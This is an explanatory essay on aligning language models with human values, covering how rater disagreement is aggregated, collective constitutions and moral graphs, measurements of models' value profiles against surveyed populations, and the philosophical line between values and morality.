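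The researchers then trained seven small models, each on feedback from one group. Answers from the model trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than those from the model trained on men's. For emotional awareness, training on feedback from liberals produced scores 0.049 higher than training on feedback from conservatives, and feedback from White people produced scores 0.046 higher than feedback from Black people. These differences are real but small, perhaps because people within each group disagreed a lot. Agreement about toxicity within the groups ranged from 0.33 to 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

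The method for handling disagreement mattered more.

| What the models learned from | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| The average rating of each answer | −0.229 |
| The majority's rating | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only the answers on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than following the majority did. It probably also gave the models more examples to learn from, since there were 5,475 toxicity ratings of 1,761 answers. But averaging worked almost as well with only one rating per answer, so the amount of data is unlikely to be the whole explanation. An average also reflects the minority's view, which a majority vote discards.

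Other technical choices also affected toxicity. Training on five-point ratings reduced it by 0.242, compared with 0.198 for yes-or-no ratings. The researchers also compared two methods of training for low toxicity and emotional awareness together. Direct preference optimization, which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model, reduced toxicity by 0.159. Group relative policy optimization, a form of reinforcement learning, reduced it by 0.020.

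Ali and colleagues conclude that inclusive methods make models safer. This goes somewhat beyond their evidence, because another language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the results using one standard of toxicity for everyone. Its scores agreed with human experts' 85% of the time, but if men and women disagree about what is toxic, a lower score can't show that the model now serves both. The experiment is better evidence that seemingly technical decisions about ratings can change a model more than the choice between men's and women's feedback does.

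### Asking for principles and for wisdom

Ratings and comparisons show what people favour but little about why. Two projects from 2023 and 2024 tried to collect people's values directly. Collective Constitutional AI (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) builds on a method in which a language model produces the comparisons for training by judging answers against a written list of principles, called a constitution. Developers normally write the constitution, but in this project members of the public suggested rules for how an AI should behave and voted on one another's suggestions. According to *C3AI* (2025), the researchers then used the votes to select suggestions, grouped and rewrote them by hand as principles, and trained and tested a model.

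According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), the resulting model performed as well as or better than one trained on the company's own constitution. The paper also argues that the public can understand and debate a constitution more easily than thousands of annotators' choices, but it describes the collective procedure as a kind of majority rule. Voting on principles one at a time can also lead to the discursive dilemma, in which the public approves every principle but rejects the answers that follow from them. A model also may not obey each principle, and *C3AI* noted that nobody had yet investigated whether models do.

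Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, argue that many of the public's statements aren't values, such as "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should always do the right thing". They explain that the voting platform favours statements with support from very different clusters of participants. This gives minorities some protection, but it also helps vague statements, because people can agree on the words while meaning different things.

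Their alternative is the moral graph, built partly from the interviews about the Christian girl considering an abortion. They follow the philosopher Charles Taylor in defining values as "criteria, used in choice, which are not merely instrumental". For example, someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend may check that it is open and quiet enough for an intimate conversation. Both are criteria, but only the intimacy matters to her for its own sake.

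On this definition, a single word can cover several values. Someone who values honesty may pay attention to how strong her evidence is, how others could misread her, or whether her words feel true to her. The researchers recorded each of these as a separate "values card", which lists what a person attends to when making a choice. Because people judge this list as well as the value's name, the cards could reduce disagreements like the one Epstein and colleagues found over what counts as humility.

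The study recruited 500 Americans, chosen to represent the country by age, sex and political affiliation. Each picked one of three questions that someone might ask a chatbot, about abortion, a disobedient child or the weapons rioters used at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. GPT-4 interviewed the participants, and if one offered a slogan, it asked about their past choices or people they admired. The interviews led 97% of participants to a values card.

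Participants read short stories, written by GPT-4, in which a fictional person moves from one value to another, and judged whether the person had become wiser. The new value is wiser if it clarifies what mattered about the old one or balances it with something else that matters. For example, a person who used to give people a list of different viewpoints might learn to help them work out their own. If most participants agreed that the person had become wiser, the researchers drew an arrow between the two values for that kind of situation.

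The finished graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. To find the wisest values, the researchers used PageRank, an algorithm developed to rank web pages. PageRank counts indirect support, so if people consider listening wiser than instructing, and patience wiser than listening, patience gains from both judgements.

About 75% of participants said they had gained respect for the others. The graph contained only one small cycle. The researchers also tracked a value they called "informed autonomy", which came up most often in 60 conversations with people who had had or considered an abortion. As more judgements came in, it rose to the top under PageRank but slipped slightly when they counted direct votes. They take this as a sign that the method can find expertise without anyone naming experts in advance, although it is only one case.

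Klingefjord and colleagues also ran two public votes of the kind used for Collective Constitutional AI, with similar samples, and the moral graph scored higher on every question about legitimacy. But they were testing their own method, and asked people about the process rather than the behaviour of a trained model. A more serious weakness is that GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change of value look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so participants may have agreed because the story was persuasive. They acknowledge this risk and hope to replace the stories with real ones.

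The graph still involves aggregation, although they present it as an alternative, because a majority decides each arrow and PageRank combines the arrows. Like the Borda count, PageRank can change the order of two values when someone adds a third. The graph's advantage is that people judge more specific values, in specific situations, after some reflection.

Later, *Chain of Alignment* (2024) proposed combining the public's wishes with expert knowledge, and *C3AI* addressed how developers should write and test constitutions. Klingefjord and colleagues said in 2024 that they were training a model on a larger graph. In 2025, Edelman and colleagues used the graph as their main example in arguing for thick models of value.

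### One model, several models or a steerable one

In a combined model, everyone whose values the developer gathers has a say in every answer, including those to other people's questions. This is reasonable when an answer affects others, as when a man asks how to keep his wife from taking a job. It is harder to justify for Ana's choice of university. A combined model could avoid choosing a winner by presenting every option, as in Overton pluralism, so even a Condorcet cycle would not be a problem. Wu and Bodhwani found only four studies of this approach that met their criteria, compared with 16 entries for steering models towards a country or subgroup.

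When users want different things, one policy for everyone can serve them poorly. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives an example with two equally common types of user and two answers, where one type benefits only from the first answer and the other only from the second. Any fixed mix of the two answers yields an average benefit of 0.5, while a system that knows each user's type can reach 1.

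Training a separate model for each group would achieve this if everybody belonged to only one group. But Ana is young, a woman and perhaps religious, and the models for those groups may give her different answers. Covering every combination of ten overlapping characteristics could take 1,024 models, most of them with very little data. Brodkey and colleagues instead train one model that takes a user's groups into account, and prove that, given enough data, no fixed mix of answers would do much better within any of the groups. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning.

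This approach assumes that the developer has named the right groups in advance and knows who belongs to them. Its guarantee is strongest when a group's members share a favourite answer. If group membership is unrelated to what people want, the worst case is no better than with one model for everyone. Nationality would often be a poor way to group people for advice like Ana's, because most variation in personal values is within countries.

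A steerable model lets Ana state her values herself, a design based on the assumptions that her own values should count most and that she can describe them. But the developer still has to choose a default for users who say nothing about their values, and limits on what any user can steer the model to do. Those limits protect other people, so there is a good case for setting them collectively, but the developer must then decide whom to ask. For example, limits drawn from a graph that 500 Americans built would also apply to people who use the model in other countries.

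## Whether a language model's own values resemble a person's or a population's

A finished model's answers will display some values, whatever defaults and limits its developer chooses, and these may differ from the values the developer intended. To describe them, a researcher has to decide whether to compare the model with a person or a population. If the model is like Ana, a questionnaire should give one profile that holds in most conversations. If it is more like Finland, the researcher needs a distribution, because a single profile would misdescribe the model.

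### Four readings of a model's answers

The simplest interpretation is that a model is a single agent with stable values. Researchers assume this, often without saying so, when they give a chatbot a questionnaire once and report the scores as its values.

Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives*, reject that view. They call a model a superposition of perspectives, a metaphor from quantum physics, where a particle can be in several states at once until someone measures it. A model learns from texts written from many points of view, and the prompt brings out one of them. They use "perspective" broadly enough to include that of a computer's log file or a program with thousands of authors, as well as that of a character.

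A third reading adds that developers later train chatbots to be helpful and harmless assistants, so one character may come to dominate the mixture without replacing it. *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (2026) comes close to this view. It attributes cultural patterns in models' answers to superposition and alignment training and uses the term "service personas", but denies that these patterns are internalised values.

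Sceptics go further and think the answers mostly reflect wording, the order of the options and chance, so any profile computed from them is an illusion.

| Reading | Same question repeated | Question reworded, or asked after an unrelated topic | Model told to play someone |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stable agent | Same answer, with a little noise | Same answer | Plays the part, then returns to its own profile |
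| Mixture of perspectives | Similar answers while the context stays the same | Answers shift, sometimes a lot | A different, coherent profile for each part |
| Trained character on top of a mixture | Similar answers | Some values shift and others hardly move | Plays most parts, but some only weakly |
| No values | Arbitrary answers, steady or not | Answers shift without a pattern | Profiles that don't hang together |

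Repeating a question does little to distinguish the four readings, because all of them allow consistent answers. Rewording the question or asking the model to play a role distinguishes them better. *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026) includes a role-play prompt that begins "Imagine that you are a person who greatly values power". The prompt doesn't mention universalism, but universalism conflicts with power, so if the model can play a coherent person, its answers should also give universalism less weight.

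### How far models lie from any country

In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared 106 models with about 95,000 people who answered the World Values Survey between 2017 and 2022. They asked each model 242 of the survey's questions in 625 situations, or about 150,000 queries per model. The situations combine five levels each of economic pressure, social norms, risk to the community and rank in a hierarchy.

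Five language models labelled each question with the Schwartz values it bears on, and the researchers kept the labels that a majority chose. They converted answers to a scale from 0 to 1 and combined them into ten scores, one per value. Each person's ten scores are a point in a ten-dimensional space, so a country's respondents form a cloud of points. A model's answers also form a cloud, with one point per situation.

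Zhang and colleagues measured the gap between two clouds with the 2-Wasserstein distance, which reflects how far the points of one cloud would have to move, at the least, to form the other. They treated each cloud as a bell curve, which makes the calculation easy. For a single value,

distance² = (difference between averages)² + (difference between standard deviations)²

Suppose a country's average for tradition is 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and a model's is 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The squared difference is 0.16 between the averages and 0.01 between the standard deviations. The squared distance is therefore 0.17, 94% of it from the averages, and the distance is about 0.41. With ten values, the part from the averages is the sum of all ten squared differences, and the part from the standard deviations also reflects differences in which values rise and fall together.

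The greatest distance between any two countries was 0.484, and most models were further than that from even their nearest country. About 91.9% of the squared distance came from the shift in averages. Of 21 models the researchers examined more closely, 11 also varied less than any national group. They call this "value crystallization" and conclude that training has concentrated the models around an idealised set of values outside the human range.

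They also sorted the survey's respondents into five types, or archetypes, by the similarity of their scores.

| Archetype | Share of respondents | Description | Distance from the world average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curious Idealist | 37.1% | High stimulation and self-direction | 0.171 |
| Quiet Conformist | 24.4% | Low on all ten values | 0.499 |
| Conventional Authority | 14.4% | High power, almost no stimulation | 0.316 |
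| Driven Achiever | 13.7% | High power and self-direction | 0.322 |
| Dynamic Challenger | 10.5% | Very high stimulation, power and self-direction | 0.691 |

Nine of the 12 models that the paper classes as closed were closest to the Dynamic Challenger, the rarest type, compared with one of the ten open models. The paper's descriptions of the types deserve some caution, because its ranking puts universalism, tradition and conformity at the top for the Driven Achiever, while its text emphasizes power and self-direction.

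### A spread of answers is not a spread of people

Suppose Ana gave the same answers in all 625 situations, so that her cloud shrank to a point. If her tradition score were 0.5, exactly her country's average, her distance from her country would be 0.2, because the country's scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 and hers do not vary. A neighbouring country with an average of 0.6 and the same spread would be only 0.1 away from Ana's country. By this measure, Ana is twice as far from her compatriots as the neighbours are, although her view is ordinary.

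A model can be far from every country just because it is consistent, as a person would be. Comparing how much their answers vary has the same problem. A country's answers vary because people differ and because chance affects each person's answers. A model's answers vary because the situations differ, and the researchers removed some of the chance variation by using the probabilities of all its possible answers. A model could change its answers between situations more than any human would and still vary less than a nation does. A fair test would put the same situations to individual people, or have the model answer in the role of many different people and compare those answers with a nation's.

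The difference in averages is better evidence that many models are unusual. If Ana always scored 0.7 for tradition, half of her squared distance from her country would come from the difference in averages and half from the difference in spread. For the models, the difference in averages accounts for over nine tenths, so their typical answers must lie well away from the national averages. But how far away seems to vary a lot by model, based on the distances from the world average that Zhang and colleagues report and compare with an average human distance of 0.527.

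| Model | Distance from the world average |
|---|---|
| Hunyuan 7B | 0.410 |
| Doubao 1.5 | 0.536 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.608 |
| GPT-5 | 0.974 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.505 |

The first three models are about as far from the center as an ordinary person. GPT-5 is nearly twice as far, and Gemini 2.5 Pro almost three times as far. Counting how many of the 95,000 respondents are at least as far from the center as GPT-5 would show whether it resembles an unusual person or no one.

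The scores are also questionable. All five labelling models linked the question about the importance of friends with both stimulation and conformity. Those two values have conflicting goals on Schwartz's circle, and caring about friends sounds more like benevolence. The formula for people's scores also doesn't centre them on each person's average, so the Quiet Conformists may just be people who rarely give high ratings.

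Studies using other questionnaires found different priorities. Nine of the 12 closed models had stimulation as their highest value, whereas *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of studies that mostly used Schwartz's own questionnaires, reports that models put universalism, benevolence, conformity and security first and give low priority to power and achievement. Stimulation conflicts with conformity and security, so both results can't be right about the same models. Newer models may differ from those in the review, but the change of questionnaire is at least as likely an explanation.

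### What changes the answers

Kovač and colleagues tested whether topics that have nothing to do with values change a model's profile. They gave the version of ChatGPT from March 2023 the portraits from Schwartz's questionnaire, one at a time, in three kinds of setting:

- after a short conversation about chess, history, poetry, grammar or jokes;
- in the format of a chat, a configuration file, or code in Python, C++ or LaTeX;
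- after a Wikipedia paragraph about a kind of music, such as jazz, gospel or heavy metal.

Kovač and colleagues repeated each test with 50 different orders of the possible answers, so the order couldn't explain the results. The conversation topic and the format each had a statistically significant effect on all ten values, and the music paragraphs affected all of them except power. Benevolence, universalism and self-direction were lower when the question came as C++ code than when it came as a chat message. The researchers report that many of the shifts they found were larger than the changes psychologists have observed in people over eight years of early adulthood.

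This is strong evidence against treating that version of ChatGPT as one stable agent. Ana might answer a questionnaire a little differently after a sad film, but she wouldn't value her parents less because the question was written as code. The results support instability more strongly than they support a mixture of perspectives. Almost any shift could be explained as a change of perspective, for example by saying that C++ brings out the perspective of programmers, and Kovač and colleagues themselves describe the shifts as hard to predict. A sceptic can accept all of these results.

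Role play is a better test of the difference. Kovač and colleagues told 16 models to answer as someone who puts great weight on certain values, and calculated

controllability = average score for the chosen values − average score for the other values

with all scores on a scale from 0 to 1. If a model's answers were arbitrary, the result would be about 0. On Schwartz's values, the March 2023 ChatGPT model reached 0.68 and GPT-4 reached 0.52. Ada, a small early model from OpenAI, scored about 0, and LLaMA-65B scored 0.09. The most controllable models had mostly had training to follow instructions, so a low score may mean that a model didn't follow the request and not that it lacked other perspectives.

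In the situations Zhang and colleagues used, social norms significantly affected eight of the ten values and rank affected six. Power, stimulation and hedonism changed the most, while universalism and benevolence hardly changed. Arbitrary answers would presumably not show this pattern, but a character whose training had reinforced concern for others would. The pattern also fits Kim and colleagues' finding that some models changed little when told to reject benevolence.

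A direct instruction can still move most values. In a follow-up with two small models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers counted a shift as large enough if it was comparable to the typical difference between two nations. On a dataset held back for testing, a prompt was enough for 17 of the 20 combinations of model and value. The researchers' predictions of which values would need more than a prompt were right in 14 cases, fewer than the 17 they would have got right by always predicting that a prompt was enough. Tradition was the only value that a prompt failed to shift far enough in both models.

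A model's answers depend somewhat on whether it reasons first. When Zhang and colleagues told models to think step by step, the average score rose by 0.056 for hedonism and 0.047 for achievement, and fell by 0.014 for power. Reasoning also made the answers 10–14% less sensitive to money, norms and rank, but 13% more sensitive to risk. Researchers who report a model's value profile therefore need to specify whether the model reasoned before answering.

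### Whether the answers add up to a person

Schwartz's circle can be used to test whether the values in a model's answers relate to one another as they do in people's answers. Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?*, looked for the circle in the answers of six models. Each model filled in the 57-item questionnaire 300 times for each of several prompts, answering all the items in a single session each time. The researchers then mapped the 19 values for each model and compared the map with one based on 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups. In the table, 0 would be a perfect match.

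| What the prompt added to the questionnaire | GPT-4 | Gemini Pro | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.61 |
| A title and surname | 0.32 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| Age, gender, job and hobby | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| A short invented life story | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| One value to emphasise | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

Rozen and colleagues conclude from the first row that a model isn't an individual with coherent priorities, but the poor match alone doesn't show this. If Ana filled in the questionnaire 300 times, her answers would differ only because of slips and moods. They wouldn't form the circle either, because it comes from differences between people. In some cases the models' answers hardly varied, which is what we would expect from a stable individual. Better evidence for the conclusion is that in other cases a model gave different answers to items that measure the same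 value.

The last row is more impressive. The prompt told the model to answer as a person who, for example, protects the environment or obeys all rules and laws. The chosen value scored highest. The prompt gave no instructions about the other 18 values, but the chosen value's neighbours on the circle scored nearly as high, and the values opposite scored lowest. This pattern is hard to reconcile with the view that models produce only arbitrary answers.

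These answers don't show that a model contains a human population, because the researchers chose which values to emphasise and so decided how many traditionalists and thrill-seekers there would be. The models may also have learned the circle of values from the large psychological literature about it. In that case, their answers show knowledge of how values relate, which an actor could have without holding those values.

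Rozen and colleagues also found that the models' average ranking of values was close to the human one, with correlations above 0.8 for many combinations of model and prompt. GPT-4 with the plain questionnaire was an exception. Rank correlation ignores the size of the gaps between values. A model could put values in the usual human order while exaggerating those gaps, so the result is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' finding that many models are far from the human average.

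*Utility Engineering* (2025) tests whether a model's choices are consistent by asking it to choose between outcomes in many scenarios and checking whether some utility function fits the choices. A utility function gives each outcome a number, and an agent that follows it always prefers the outcome with the higher number. No such function fits someone who prefers Lisbon to Toronto, Toronto to Oslo and Oslo to Lisbon. According to the paper, more capable models have more coherent preferences.

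If that trend holds, the sceptical reading will become less plausible for stronger models. But a model could have one coherent ranking in a chat and another when writing code, so coherence isn't by itself evidence that the model is one agent rather than a mixture. Preferences also needn't rest on lasting values. The paper still warns that changing a model's outward behaviour may not be enough to control it as it becomes more autonomous. This seems right if the same ranking guides the model's choices in untested settings.

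In *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to map which values affect which others inside a model. They asked two small models, Gemma-2B and Llama3-8B, questions about 17 values. Between rounds they changed either the role in the prompt, such as an energy manager with a given name and personality type, or one feature of the model's internal activity. They then used an algorithm to draw a graph in which an arrow from one value to another means that changing the first tends to change the second.

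On new questions and new roles, the values that the graph predicted would change did so 57–74% of the time, compared with 46–56% for the rest. So the changes have some structure, though the predictions are rough. A second graph, which GPT-4o drew using Schwartz's theory, was no use, because the values it predicted would change did so less often than the others.

Kang and colleagues take this to mean that the models' values have a different structure from human values. But they compared the models with one language model's reading of a theory of human values, and Schwartz's circle describes which values go together across people, not which ones cause others to change. Supporting the conclusion would require a similar experiment on people. Another result from the study is more relevant to the four readings. Changing the role shifted an average of 14.6 of the 17 values in Gemma and 7.7 in Llama,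 which looks much more like a mixture than a single agent, at least in models this small.

### The assistant's character

A questionnaire may be a poor guide to a model's everyday behaviour. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* reports that the values in questionnaire answers frequently diverge from those in open-ended conversations. *Values in the Wild* avoids this problem by studying conversations. Its researchers sampled 700,000 conversations with Claude from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which the answer depended more on judgement than on facts. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet label each value in the answers, defining a value as any consideration about what is good or important that seemed to guide the response.

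Helpfulness appeared in 23.4% of these conversations, professionalism in 22.9%, transparency in 17.4%, clarity in 16.6% and thoroughness in 14.3%. But three quarters of the 3,307 values each appeared in fewer than 0.04% of conversations. Filial piety, or duty to one's parents, was one of the less common values, and it could well come up in an answer to Ana. "Healthy boundaries" was typical of relationship advice and "historical accuracy" of answers about controversial events.

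Claude often repeated the user's values, such as "authenticity", but responded to "deception" with "honesty" and "ethical integrity". It strongly resisted the user's values in 3.0% of conversations, mostly when a request was likely to break Anthropic's rules.

We would expect a trained character on top of a mixture to express a few values in most conversations and many others only in particular situations. We would expect the same of a single good adviser, who keeps the same values but talks about boundaries with one client and accuracy with another because they ask different questions. To tell these two explanations apart, researchers would have to check whether the model usually favors the same value when the same two values conflict in different conversations.

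The labels "clarity" and "thoroughness" may describe standards for doing the job well more than values in Schwartz's sense. Human reviewers judged that the labels fitted the conversations 98.8% of the time, but a value label can fit an answer even if that value didn't guide it.

More direct evidence for the third reading comes from Zhang and colleagues, who compared several families of open models before and after their training as assistants. In the three pairs they illustrate in most detail, Bloom-7B, Llama2-7B and Llama3.1-8B, the trained version's answers clustered more tightly around a different centre. The direction of the shift depended on the developer. Training moved Qwen models almost straight towards the human average, but early Llama models in a rather different direction. Alignment training thus seems to give a model a more definite character, though not necessarily one more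 typical of people.

Zhang and colleagues think that the character also becomes more concentrated as models become more capable, but their results show that this trend isn't general. The clouds got tighter from GPT-2 to GPT-5. But in their main table, the closed models had a larger average spread than the open ones (0.159 against 0.110), and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, which are among the more capable models in the table, had the largest spreads (0.453 and 0.480).

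On the whole, the evidence best fits the view that a model has a trained character on top of a mixture. This view explains why concern for others stays fairly steady under pressure, why a model can play coherent people with other priorities, and why training as an assistant narrows the range of answers. The sceptics are right that a single questionnaire, in one format and one context, can't establish what a model values, but the role-play results contradict their broader claim. Much of the evidence comes from older or small models, and the balance between character and mixture may be different in current ones.

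### Choosing a unit for the purpose

A company that wants to know how its chatbot advises people like Ana should study one version of the model, with the system prompt it will use, on one kind of request. Zhang and colleagues found that profiles change between releases in the same family, so a result for one release may not hold for the next. The company should collect many conversations about leaving home, vary details that shouldn't matter, and report how often the advice favours each option. An average alone would hide cases where a small change in wording reversed the advice.

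To find out whether an assistant's values are unusual, researchers should treat it as one respondent and compare it with individual people, using the same questions and scoring for both. They can then say, for instance, that its answers give more weight to self-direction than those of 95% of Bulgarians. Comparing it with Bulgaria as a whole confuses where its values lie with how little its answers disagree with one another.

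The assistant's default profile is of little use to a health ministry that wants to simulate public opinion. Abels and colleagues' survey-based personas suit that purpose better.

When an agent acts with little supervision, its choices matter most. If Ana's parents let a program order stock and deal with customers for the shop, its ratings of portraits of imaginary people matter less than whether it makes the same trade-off between profit and honesty when the task arrives as an email, a spreadsheet or a piece of code.

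## What separates values from morality

Many people would say that profit and honesty are different kinds of thing, but a program that weighs one against the other treats them as the same kind. Ana's parents are free to care less about profit than other shopkeepers do. But if they care little about honesty and overcharge a customer, the customer can say that they did wrong, and they could not defend themselves by pointing out that honesty ranks low in their value profile.

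Perhaps moral values are a subset of values, and her parents lack an important one. Or perhaps a moral judgement is a different kind of thing, because it concerns what people must do rather than what is worth pursuing. Some philosophers and psychologists doubt that there is a sharp line between values and morality.

### Two ambiguous words

The philosopher William Frankena distinguished two senses of "moral", one opposed to "immoral" and the other to "non-moral". A judgement is moral in the second sense if it is about morality rather than something like taste or prudence. Someone who condemns interracial marriage is making a moral judgement in this sense, though a terrible one. The dispute about values and morality concerns what makes a judgement moral in the second sense.

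"Morality" is ambiguous too, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Morality* explains. In the descriptive sense, a morality is a code of conduct that a society, a group or a person accepts. In the normative sense, morality is the code that all rational people would endorse under certain conditions. The descriptive morality of Ana's village may require the eldest child to stay with the parents, even if Ana has no such duty in the normative sense. The entry compares this with food. People regard some indigestible things as food, but we can still ask what it would be rational to regard as food.

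Rational endorsement can't be the whole definition of morality, because rational people might also endorse a code of prudence, such as saving for old age. The philosopher Bernard Gert used the idea of a public system, a set of rules that everyone it applies to can know and can follow without being irrational. Games come close to this, but players can usually quit a game, and no rational person can quit morality. Morality is also informal, like a basketball game in a park, where there is no referee and players have to settle fouls among themselves. Gert could therefore accept that some moral disagreements have no single right answer, although people agree about most cases.

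### What is good and what is required

Philosophers call words such as "good" and "admirable" evaluative, and words such as "required", "permitted" and "forbidden" deontic. Evaluative judgements come in degrees, while deontic judgements do not. One way of life can be a little better than another, but a person is either permitted to leave or not, and is required to stay only if leaving would be wrong.

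There is a good case that requirements still rest on values. Like independence and ambition, honesty and justice are lasting standards that guide choices in many situations, and people weigh the two kinds against each other. Ana could hardly decide about Toronto if she couldn't weigh what she owes her parents against what she wants for herself. Oyserman suggests that the values behind moral judgements affect people's feelings more viscerally, which would make them unusual values, but values still. Utilitarians go further and derive requirements from what is good. John Stuart Mill defined morality as the rules that would secure a happy existence, as far as possible, if people followed them.

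A ranking of actions from better to worse doesn't show which ones are required. Gert thought that being charitable is always morally good and being uncharitable isn't immoral, but that killing, deceiving or breaking a promise always needs a justification. The table applies two possible rules to Ana, using invented scores for how much each option would help her parents.

| What Ana does | Help to her parents (0–10) | Rule: do what helps them most | Rule: harm no one and keep your promises |
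|---|---|---|---|
| Stays and runs the shop | 9 | Required | Optional |
| Leaves, but does the accounts every Sunday | 6 | Wrong | Optional |
| Leaves and does no accounts, having promised nothing | 2 | Wrong | Optional |
| Leaves and does no accounts, having promised to do them | 2 | Wrong | Wrong |

People who accept different rules can agree on every score and still disagree about what Ana must do. Under the rule about promises, the options in the last two rows also get different verdicts, although they help her parents equally.

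Someone who regards morality as a subset of values can reply that the table should include keeping promises as a value with a large weight of its own, which would separate the last two rows. But a program that gives keeping a promise 100 points and an hour of fun 1 point would advise Ana to break her promise for 101 hours of fun. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that nobody thinks it justified to cheat or deceive someone just to pay for a fantastic vacation. Small pleasures can't justify breaking a promise, however many there are, although a medical emergency can. A program could still compute this by first ruling out the options that wrong someone and then weighing the rest, so that the moral requirement limits the weighing instead of being one more weight.

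Bernard Williams thought that philosophers give moral obligation too much importance. He contrasted ethics, which covers the whole question of how to live, with "the morality system", a narrower institution centred on obligation. For Williams, whether Ana would flourish in Toronto is an ethical question even if she would wrong nobody by going or staying. (Usage varies, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Morality* suggests that there may be no difference between ethics and morality.) Williams criticised features of the morality system as parochial products of secularised Christianity. The anthropologist James Laidlaw replies that many of those features are common outside the West. If so, the idea of strict obligation is not peculiar to the West, but Williams could still be right that it answers only some of Ana's questions.

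### Five proposed marks of the moral

If moral judgements differ in kind from other judgements, some feature should distinguish them. Wong's *Morality, Definition of* divides the proposed features into formal ones, such as universal scope and overriding importance, and material ones, which concern benefit and harm. The table checks three cases for five such features. One case, the food taboo, comes from a study in the Indian city of Bhubaneswar, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*. Orthodox Hindus there judged it seriously wrong for a widow to eat fish two or three times a week.

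| Proposed mark | Valuing ambition | Keeping a promise one would rather break | A widow avoiding fish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerns other people | Not usually | Yes | Yes, given what the community believes |
| Holds whatever one wants | No | Yes | Yes, for those who accept it |
| Applies to everyone in the same position | No | Yes | Perhaps only within the religion |
| Serious | To some people, very | Often not | Yes, for those who accept it |
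| Failure deserves blame | No | Usually | Yes, for those who accept it |

Keeping a promise has most of the typical features of morality and ambition has few, but each feature has exceptions. Thomas Hobbes and John Stuart Mill confined morality to conduct that affects others. But Immanuel Kant's theory seems to make neglecting one's talents a moral failing. If so, some ambition could be a duty even for someone alone on an island. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong points out that many people morally condemn harmless acts such as burning a flag. Their judgement is a moral one even though it may be mistaken.

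A moral demand is also supposed to hold whatever a person wants. If Ben has promised to open the shop on Saturday and a friend then invites him to go fishing, his wish to go doesn't release him from the promise. But etiquette has the same feature, since chewing with one's mouth open is rude even if one cares nothing for manners. Philosophers also dispute whether morality gives everyone a reason to obey it. Philippa Foot seems to have held that such a reason must come from a person's commitments or interests, so someone without relevant ones might act immorally without being irrational.

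Universal scope doesn't separate morality from other values either. Anyone who thinks that Ben should keep his promise should presumably say the same about anyone else in his position. But a man who gives away half his income may consider this his duty and still think it too much to ask of others, whom he regards as less good than himself but not as immoral. Alasdair MacIntyre, drawing on Sartre, argued that many moral judgements don't generalise. Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother, might decide that he must stay without thinking that every son in his place must do so. Some universal advice also isn't moral, such as the advice that everyone with a toothache should see a dentist.

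R. M. Hare and others held that people treat moral principles as more important than any other kind. But a promise to return a pencil is a moral matter of little importance. Ambition or religious devotion can matter more to a person than any moral rule, and this is not obviously irrational. Henry Sidgwick despaired of showing that reason requires people to choose morality over their own interests.

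Blame is the remaining candidate for what separates values from morality. People blame Ben for breaking a promise but not for lacking ambition. But teachers also scold pupils for talking without raising a hand, which breaks only a convention, and nobody deserves blame for falling short of a moral ideal such as giving a kidney to a stranger. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Morality* adds that a definition based on punishment would need further conditions to distinguish morality from criminal law.

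These exceptions are the best argument that there is no sharp line between values and morality. After decades of work, philosophers have not come close to agreeing on any distinguishing feature of morality. Followers of Ludwig Wittgenstein concluded that "moral" is a family-resemblance term, which applies to things that overlap in various ways without all sharing one feature. But a blurred line can still separate clear cases, such as the promise and the ambition. It is also possible that the things people call moral have no common feature, but the rules in the code that rational people would endorse do.

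### What people treat as moral

The psychologist Elliot Turiel used some of the philosophers' criteria for morality in experiments. From the 1970s, he and his colleagues told children about a child who hits another or pushes someone off a swing, and about a child who wears pyjamas to school. They asked whether each act was wrong, and whether it would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it or in another place. Turiel classed a judgement as moral if the child thought the act wrong regardless of authority and place, and as conventional if the child thought it wrong only because of a local rule.

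By age four, and often earlier, most children distinguished moral rules from conventions. They usually explained that hitting is wrong because it hurts someone, and that wearing pyjamas to school is wrong because of what people expect or what the teacher says. This finding was important because Jean Piaget and Lawrence Kohlberg had thought that young children see all rules in much the same way. Turiel defined the moral domain as judgements about justice, rights and welfare.

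The experiment contrasts two kinds of rule, which isn't quite the same as contrasting morality with other values. A child can admire ambition without thinking that an unambitious classmate has broken a rule. Turiel's results support the view that even young children recognise a special kind of wrong, but they don't show whether that kind of wrong depends on values.

Richard Shweder and his colleagues doubted that Turiel's definition applied everywhere. The judgement about the widow comes from their study, in which they also asked participants about an eldest son who has a haircut and eats chicken the day after his father's death. Americans in Chicago saw nothing wrong with either act, while the Indian participants treated both as moral offences. Turiel and his colleagues replied that the two groups disagreed about the facts. The Indian participants believed that the son's meal would keep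 his father's soul from salvation, and that eating fish could arouse the widow sexually and lead her to offend her husband's spirit. On this interpretation, both groups condemn harm and differ only about what causes it.

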